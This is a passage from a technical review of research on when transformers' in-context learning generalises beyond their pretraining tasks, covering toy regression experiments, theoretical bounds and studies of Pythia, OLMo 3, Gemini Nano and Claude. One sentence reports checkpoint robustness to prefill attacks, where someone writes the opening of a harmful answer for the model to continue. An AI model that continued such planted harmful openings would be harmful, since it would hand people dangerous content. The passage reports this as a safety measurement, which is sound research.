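Success on tasks between the two subspaces is more surprising for a transformer than for a linear layer, because a transformer could have learned to detect which subspace a task belongs to, and that rule would fail on combinations of the two. But the pretraining prompts had 150 clean examples in 20 dimensions, so detecting the subspace would hardly have improved the predictions, and pretraining did little to favour specialisation. Shorter or noisier prompts would be a harder test.

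### Tasks from a cone

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used pretraining tasks that favoured specialisation more strongly. All weight vectors have length 1, and those used in pretraining lie within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, forming a cone. At $\phi = 180°$ the cone covers every direction. The team trained ten-layer transformers on prompts of 50 examples in ten dimensions, with $\phi$ ranging from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each model on tasks at every angle from the centre of the cone.

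With clean labels, models trained on cones narrower than about 120° did well inside the cone and worse outside it. Models trained on cones of about 120° or wider did equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the cone's centre. With label noise of variance 0.25 in pretraining, the transition moved to about 135°. It was also near 135° in a classification version, where the label depends only on the sign of $w^\top x$.

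With clean labels and enough examples, a prompt determines the weight vector, so knowing the cone adds nothing. When labels are noisy, that knowledge still improves predictions, and a specialised procedure keeps its advantage for longer. This would explain why noisy pretraining tasks seem to require wider coverage before a model learns a general procedure.

The specialised models had lower errors than least squares on short prompts from inside the cone, which they could achieve only by using what they had learned about the cone. Above the transition, the models' errors were close to those of least squares, though they didn't reach exactly zero after ten examples.

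The threshold was about the same for models with two, three and ten layers, and for tasks in three and ten dimensions. A 120° cone contains 75% of all directions in three dimensions and 94% in ten, so the share of directions covered can't determine the threshold. In ten dimensions, a model at the threshold has only 6% of directions left to generalise to, although they include the ones furthest from anything in pretraining.

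Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of distinct tasks as well. They trained 480 models, four for each combination of twelve angles and ten task counts from 4 to 2,048. Counting a loss below 1% of the largest possible value as success, they found three regions:

- With few tasks for the width of the cone, models fitted the pretraining tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cone.
- With many tasks from a narrow cone, they solved new tasks inside the cone but not outside it.
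- With many tasks from a wide cone, they solved new tasks in every direction.

The boundary for success outside the cone ran diagonally across the grid, so the outcome depended on both the angle and the number of tasks. The threshold of Raventós and colleagues concerns failure on tasks from the pretraining distribution, since they drew their test tasks from that distribution.

Two theories that work elsewhere would have given wrong predictions here. One is that the model learns the best possible rule for its pretraining tasks, which is exact Bayesian prediction. An exact Bayesian predictor gives no probability to weight vectors outside the cone, so at best it uses the nearest one inside. For a 120° cone and a task at 175°, that vector is 55° away and the error would be 85% of the labels' variance, but the transformer's error was close to zero.

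The other is the theory of linear attention. Reversing the weight vector reverses every label, and so reverses the average and the layer's prediction, which makes the error on the task $-w$ the same as on $w$. A linear layer trained on a narrow cone would therefore do as well on the opposite cone as on its own, but the softmax transformers failed there. Kwon and colleagues' condition doesn't explain the threshold either, because even a 15° cone spans all ten dimensions. For softmax models, lying within the span of the training tasks seems to be necessary but not sufficient for generalisation.

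The argument is therefore weakest in the step from pretraining tasks to procedure. Several procedures can fit the pretraining tasks about equally well, and the 120° threshold has so far been observed but not derived from theory. Once measured, however, the threshold is a usable rule for models of this kind. Repeated runs with new tasks and new starting weights gave consistent results.

### New kinds of function

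These test tasks were all linear. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three GPT-2 models, each on a different kind of function in 20 dimensions: linear functions, weighted sums of squared inputs, and small neural networks with a single hidden layer. They then tested each model on the other two kinds.

None of the models learned the new kind of function. Given enough examples, each had about the same error as a function of the kind it was trained on, fitted to the prompt by gradient descent. The linear and quadratic models also showed a sharp peak in error at exactly 20 examples. Least squares has such a peak when the data don't follow its assumptions, because fitting all 20 labels exactly distorts its weights.

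This suggests that a model won't necessarily learn whatever rule its prompt contains. But the models seem to have kept the procedures they learned in training, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. In one case, we can calculate the result. With normally distributed inputs, the square of an input is uncorrelated with every input, so the best linear fit to a weighted sum of squares is zero. A model that fits linear functions should then give predictions close to zero on long prompts, and adding more examples should not change that.

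Wang and colleagues used the same idea to explain how language models can classify sentences even when the prompt replaces labels such as "positive" and "negative" with meaningless strings such as "foo" and "bar". A model can do this without learning a new task, by finding a context example similar to the query and copying its label.

To test this, they built a task in which a linear function sorts inputs into groups, and a shift that changes from prompt to prompt determines which symbol labels each group. They trained models on shifts of 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000 or 100 to 2,000, then tested them on shifts of 3,000 to 3,100, which use symbols that never served as labels in training. Only the model trained on the widest range did well, because it had learned to copy unfamiliar labels.

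All three models failed when the linear function was replaced with a quadratic one. A wider range of shifts no longer helped, even though the right symbol usually appeared in the prompt. To copy the right symbol, a model must identify which examples count as similar to the query, and these models had learned similarity only for linear functions. Llama-3-8B, a language model, likewise scored near chance on a new random mapping between words but did much better when it could look up the answer in the prompt.

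In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one model on all three kinds of function and tested it on square roots, cubes, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and a network with a different activation function. On each, it did about as well as the best of the three specialised models. They conclude that a model picks the pretraining function class with the lowest error on the prompt. They also prove a version of this for an idealised Bayesian predictor, which in addition favours pretraining tasks whose inputs resemble those in the prompt. If one class fits the labels better and another has more similar inputs, the theorem doesn't determine which class the predictor favours.

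The experiment is weaker support than it seems, because the neural-network model was the best of the three on all four tests. A mixed model that always treated unfamiliar functions as neural networks would have produced the same results. A model can also fall back on a familiar class only if one roughly fits, and Yadlowsky and colleagues' model had no such class for an even blend of a line and a wave.

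### General bounds

Each of these results covers one kind of shift. A general bound would limit the damage from any change of tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues prove one that uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance by which one has to move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. They apply it at two levels, first to compare two tasks and then to compare two distributions of tasks. If $\mathbb P$ is the pretraining distribution and $\mathbb Q$ the test distribution, then any predictor $f$ of the kind they consider satisfies

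$$|\text{error}_{\mathbb Q}(f) - \text{error}_{\mathbb P}(f)| \le C\cdot \mathbb W_1(\mathbb P,\mathbb Q).$$

The damage therefore grows at most in proportion to the distance. The constant $C$ depends on how much small changes in the prompt can change the loss and the transformer's output.

This bound is very loose for deep models. The proof multiplies together one factor of $(1+L_g)(1+2L_A)$ per layer, where $L_g$ and $L_A$ limit how strongly the layer's feedforward part and its attention can respond to changes in their input. If both are 1, the factor is 6, and for 12 layers the constant exceeds two billion. The theorem also assumes a bounded loss, so the bound would exceed the largest possible loss for all but the tiniest shifts.

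A better constant would solve only part of the problem, because a bound that depends just on how far tasks move has to allow for the worst direction they could move in. In Kwon and colleagues' setting, turning every pretraining task by 45 degrees adds no error if the task ends up between the two subspaces, but adds error equal to half of the labels' variance if the task leaves their span.

Liu, Xie and colleagues also bound the excess error for a prompt of $k$ examples. This bound has an additional term proportional to $k^{-1/(d_x+d_y)}$, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the dimensions of the inputs and labels. With 20-dimensional inputs and a single number as the label, halving this term requires about two million times as many examples. Their transformer learned such tasks from a few dozen examples. They tested changes in label noise but did not test the bound on task shift.

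*Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) measures the shift by likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the same data are under the test and pretraining distributions. Its guarantee requires this ratio to have a finite moment of some order $\gamma > 1$. The guarantee contains the factor $(\gamma-1)/\gamma$, which falls from ½ at $\gamma = 2$ to 0.09 at $\gamma = 1.1$, so convergence slows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A likelihood ratio has no finite value where the pretraining probability is zero, so this approach can't cover tasks outside Goddard and colleagues' cone or between Kwon and colleagues' subspaces. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) instead analyses an adversarial shift of the tasks in in-context regression.

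For now, the useful predictions come from measured thresholds and from theories of particular models, such as Letey and colleagues' formula. The general upper bounds are valid but too loose to show whether a given model will fail on a given shift.

### Why safety researchers want such predictions

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes this problem in its research agenda because a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. AISI's *Learning Theory* describes most current explanations of off-distribution failures in language models as after-the-fact stories, and calls for quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures. It also calls for the simplest toy settings in which such a failure is the most probable outcome of training. The cone experiments already provide one such setting. A transformer trained on many clean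 linear tasks from a 60° cone will solve new tasks inside the cone and very likely fail on those opposite it. No theory yet predicts the 120° threshold without training the models.

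## What is known about large language models

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote every pretraining task themselves and usually gave the models vectors of numbers. A large language model is instead trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Nobody has a list of the tasks in that text, so researchers can't count the distinct ones, measure how widely they vary, or be sure that a test task is new to the model.

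Words also carry information that bare vectors lack. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports that meaningful variable names let language models predict numbers from less data.

There is also no agreed measure of difficulty. The signal strength $R$ and the pretraining margin have exact definitions only in simple models, and ranking tasks by apparent complexity works poorly. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) tested six rules of increasing complexity. Models applied a directly observable rule perfectly after five examples, but averaged about 14% accuracy on the other five rules after 20 examples. Among those five, accuracy was higher on a quadratic rule than on the supposedly simpler sum.

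Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from changing the difficulty of the prompts, not of the pretraining tasks.

### Random tokens and saved checkpoints

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, asked whether in-context learning merely repeats memorised text. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during pretraining. Four of the six tasks use randomly chosen tokens, so their prompts almost certainly never occurred in the training data:

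- **Copying.** A random sequence appears twice, and the model must supply the last token of the second copy.
- **Copying with gaps.** Different filler tokens interrupt the two copies.
- **Word index.** Each example lists a few tokens and then repeats the one at a fixed position.
- **Word content.** Each example lists tokens and gives a label that depends on which marker token the list contains.

The other two tasks require stored knowledge. In one, the model translates common words. In the other, the prompt swaps the capitals of two countries, and the model must name the new capital of one of them.

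Every model with at least 410 million parameters copied plain sequences with at least 93% accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply in harder settings. Memorised text can't explain the high accuracy on plain sequences, which supports the finding from small models that pretraining can produce a general procedure.

| Task | 410 million | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, no gap | 98% | 100% | 100% |
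| Copying, gap of 10 tokens | 45% | 76% | 71% |
| Word index, first of four | 62% | 86% | 78% |
| Word index, second of four | 13% | 18% | 22% |
| Word index, last of four | 63% | 89% | 90% |
| Word content, no distractors | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Word content, 10 distractors | 66% | 61% | 67% |

The largest model did slightly worse on "copy the second token" than it would have by picking one of the four tokens at random, even though the rule is as short as "copy the first". This supports the earlier suspicion that code length is a poor measure of how hard a procedure is to learn.

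The gap results also show that the models use more than a simple induction head. In this task, the token just before the answer is the same in both copies, so an induction head alone would copy the right answer however long the gap was.

Accuracy also depended on how common the tokens were. Niu and colleagues estimated this from each token's number in the model's vocabulary, since common tokens usually have lower numbers. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between token number and copying accuracy was −0.76. They conclude that the models don't run a symbolic algorithm, which would work on any token. But a model could have a general copying procedure and still fail on rare tokens because it had learned poor vectors for them. Hill and colleagues' regression model similarly failed on input directions that pretraining had left out.

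More training didn't remove these differences. The link with token frequency weakened until about step 20,000, then stayed roughly constant through the final step, 143,000. Easy and hard settings of the same task also improved and worsened together, and the gap between them persisted.

Copying first appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, but Pythia has no checkpoints between those steps, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks. Translation improved gradually, and its best accuracy followed a smooth curve as model size increased. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that in-context abilities develop predictably. But the curve was fitted to models that already existed, and accuracy on the swapped capitals fluctuated during training.

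### Switching back and forth in OLMo 3

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much larger fluctuations in OLMo 3, a family of open models. They built eight tasks in which the correct answers to the examples also form a pattern. In four tasks every example has the same answer, and in the other four the answers form a series. In all eight, the correct answer to the final question breaks the pattern.

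| Task | Examples | Final question | Pattern | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tracing | 8 | Output of a program that adds 13 to 22 | 10 | 35 |
| Letter counting | 4 | Number of r's in "nontool" | 2 | 0 |
| Logic | 64 | All hares are lagomorphs; is the lagomorph Frank a hare? | True | False |
| Algebra | 4 | Solve 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Number words | 10 | Six minus five | Eleven | One |
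| Letters | 10 | Third letter of "BLANK" | K | A |
| Arithmetic, answers rising by 1 | 32 | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Arithmetic, answers rising by 2 | 32 | 68 − 62 | 66 | 6 |

The 32-billion-parameter model did the underlying task more often than the 7-billion-parameter model, but could suddenly stop doing so. On arithmetic problems whose answers rose by 1, it scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter model followed patterns more consistently and stayed near 0% on letter counting throughout pretraining.

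Both rules fit every example in these prompts, just as both the induction head and the positional shortcut fit Kawata and colleagues' training sequences. Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable while performance on these tasks varied widely. These results support the claim that good performance on familiar data doesn't determine which procedure a model will use elsewhere.

Wen and colleagues found large swings in the probabilities of the two answers as well as in accuracy. Accuracy alone could in principle change a lot after a small change in the probabilities, if the two answers were almost equally probable. A single further training step barely changed the probabilities, even with a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings without eliminating them.

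The repeated switching doesn't fit a simple extension of Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, in which evidence for the more accurate predictor keeps growing and the model switches at most once. But it doesn't refute the formula for stored tasks, because following a pattern isn't the same as recalling a stored task, and subtracting correctly also relies on knowledge in the weights.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the two procedures compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which one the model uses. To test this, they continued training a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint on data from periods of the original run that had favoured one behaviour. The model then showed that behaviour consistently, whereas it switched more often when trained on random data. This is good evidence that data affect the choice, but the experiment covered only one of the eight tasks.

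The choice of procedure also varied between similar datasets. In another test, the examples had reversed labels, such as "negative" for a favourable film review, and the model had to follow the reversal. Across checkpoints, the correlation between performance on two film-review datasets was only 0.43. It was near zero between sentiment and topic classification, but high between paraphrased versions of the same dataset. The procedure a checkpoint uses on one dataset may therefore be a poor predictor of the procedure it uses on another.

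Standard measures of a network's complexity didn't predict the behaviour well either. Even with the best layer chosen for each measure, average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, compared with about 0.4 for a random measure.

The tests were more useful for choosing checkpoints. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on them, taken after 4.5 trillion training tokens, and one that did badly, taken after 4.9 trillion. After identical fine-tuning on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on difficult science questions and the second 29.8%. After general fine-tuning, the first was also more robust to attacks in which someone writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue (53% against 21%). Behaviour on ambiguous prompts may therefore help predict behaviour elsewhere, though this is only one pair of checkpoints.

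### Answering from the weights or the prompt

A language model may also have to choose between a memorised fact and a conflicting statement in its prompt. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, describe this choice with a simple gate:

$$f(\tilde x) = \alpha(\tilde x)\,g(x) + \big(1-\alpha(\tilde x)\big)\,h(\tilde x).$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the whole prompt and $x$ is the query. The predictor $g$ uses what the weights store about the query, while $h$ averages the context labels, giving more weight to examples similar to the query. The ideal gate $\alpha$ is 1 when $g$ has the lower expected error on that prompt and 0 otherwise. Chan and colleagues prove that a gate trained by a gradient method can approach this ideal gate using only training losses.

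The stored predictor improves as the same query recurs in training. With $C$ classes and $N_x$ examples of the query, its excess loss is at most about $\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log N_x}{N_x}$. More training can't reduce the in-context predictor's loss below a certain minimum, because its attention always gives some weight to irrelevant examples.

One setting has ten classes, eight context examples and labels that are correct 99.9% of the time. If one context example is irrelevant, the in-context loss can't fall below about 0.028, and the predictor stored in the weights does better than the in-context one after at most about 1,900 examples. If four are irrelevant, the minimum loss is about 0.127, and about 200 examples are enough. The model therefore tends to rely on its weights when the context is harder and on the prompt when the query is rarer.

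Small transformers mostly behaved as the theory predicts. They stopped using the context sooner for common classes than for rare ones. With enough noise in the inputs, memorising was so hard that they kept using the context. But on images of handwritten characters with strong noise, the model stopped using the context even though a model trained to rely on its weights never outperformed one trained to use the context.

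In theory, label noise can favour either copying a label from the context or recalling the usual label, depending on whether the errors repeat. If each label is independently wrong with probability 10%, a label copied from one relevant context example will differ from the query's label 18% of the time, while the usual label will differ from it only 10% of the time. If the context and the query always share the same error, copying is never wrong.

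Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on where eight people live. Half of the names and cities were invented. They then asked the model where a person lives, once with the question alone and once after a statement that the person lives in the imaginary city of Kjheergg.

| Person | City in fine-tuning | Answer to question alone | Answer after the statement |
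|---|---|---|---|
| Cxx1h | Lkkl | Lkkl | Kxxh |
| Vzbiik | Plooqujhd | Bratislava | Kjheergg |
| Mmojkr | Nwops | Milwaukee | Kjheergg |
| Trrrrqe | Qtbnaaa | Qtbnaaa | Qtbnaaa |
| Benjamin | Buenos Aires | Buenos Aires | Kjheergg |
| Liz | London | London | Kjheergg |
| Kaitlyn | Kingston | Kingston | Kingston |
| Wiesa | Warsaw | Warsaw | Kjee |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered "Kjheergg" every time. Afterwards, it gave that answer for only four of the eight people, so memorisation had weakened its use of the prompt. This supports the finding from small models that memorised answers can displace a procedure learned in context.

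The gate explains some of the individual answers. The model followed the prompt for Vzbiik and Mmojkr, whose cities it hadn't learned. But it had learned the cities of Benjamin, Liz and Kaitlyn with near certainty, and it ignored the prompt only for Kaitlyn. "Kxxh" and "Kjee" look like failed attempts to copy Kjheergg, which a choice between two predictors doesn't explain. When the statement named Toronto instead, the model almost always followed it. This agrees with Niu and colleagues' finding that familiar tokens are easier to copy, though eight people are too few to test the theory in detail.

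### Comparisons with reference algorithms

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 252 versions of standard classifiers. Claude received labeled data as text and had to classify new points without tools, so it couldn't run a classification program.

Researchers gave Claude 60 labeled points in two dimensions and asked it to label a grid of 400, on 20 tasks ranging from separate clusters to spirals. Its answers agreed with a Gaussian process, which makes similar predictions for nearby points, on 91.6% of the grid, and with one-nearest-neighbour on 91.0%. Qwen3-235B, another language model, also behaved most like distance-based methods. This behavior resembles the local averaging that softmax layers learn in small models, but the comparison covers only predictions, and the two best-matching methods are too close to tell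 apart.

The match disappeared with more dimensions. On 11 datasets, most with between 6 and 60 input columns, no classifier agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki also used random matrices to spread two-dimensional tasks over up to 64 columns. This added no information, and the standard classifiers did as well as before or better, but Claude's accuracy fell rapidly. Claude could still find and copy a column containing the answers among 60 others, so it could read the table.

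Claude benefited little from a stronger signal. The researchers moved one class away from the other in five steps, from overlapping centres to complete separation. As the classes separated, logistic regression improved about four times as fast as Claude. At full separation, the other methods succeeded, but Claude's score was only 40% of the way from the score for guessing the most common class to the best standard score. A model that averaged would benefit greatly from the stronger signal, so Frei and Vardi's theory doesn't apply to Claude on such tables.

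Transformers can do these tasks on tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki note that TabPFN and similar models, which are built and trained for tables, do very well on them. This fits the claim from work on small models that pretraining tasks shape the procedure a model uses in context, although the table models also differ from Claude in design.

Memorisation can distort such comparisons. The researchers removed every example of one class from the prompt, so no method that relied only on the prompt could predict that class. Claude still recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on two well-known datasets, so the researchers excluded these and two others from the main analysis. Claude's explanations were also unreliable. On 10 of the 20 two-dimensional tasks, neither its predictions nor its stated rule matched the data.

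Stored knowledge also matters in ordinary text classification. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave three language models, a nearest-neighbour classifier and logistic regression the same examples, chosen for their similarity to the query. When the examples were highly relevant, the language models mostly agreed with both classifiers, and slightly more with nearest neighbour. But the examples were already the query's nearest neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the most common label in the prompt. A model with a general bias toward common labels would also agree with it.

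GPT-4o-mini was 92% accurate on film reviews with either one example or 30, while the classifiers never exceeded 74%. The model could evidently already recognise a favourable review, so its accuracy on this task reveals little about how it learns from examples.

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using random functions of one to four variables, some smooth and some rough. With up to 49 examples, the errors of Qwen-3 models approached those of a Gaussian process that was given the functions' smoothness. They were also well below the expected error of nearest neighbour, but that is a weak test. At the reported variances, the noise is as large as the signal, so always answering zero would do at least as well as nearest neighbour.

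The models' predictions seemed to favour rough functions in one dimension. But the method gave the same result for Gaussian processes that assumed smooth functions, so it can't reliably identify a model's assumptions.

Akata and colleagues also fine-tuned models on smooth functions, which is the closest of these comparisons to changing the difficulty of the pretraining tasks. Errors on new smooth functions fell towards those of the Gaussian process. This agrees with Collins and colleagues' finding that a softmax layer adapts to the steepness of its training functions. But fine-tuning may only have made the predictions less noisy, without changing the models' procedure.
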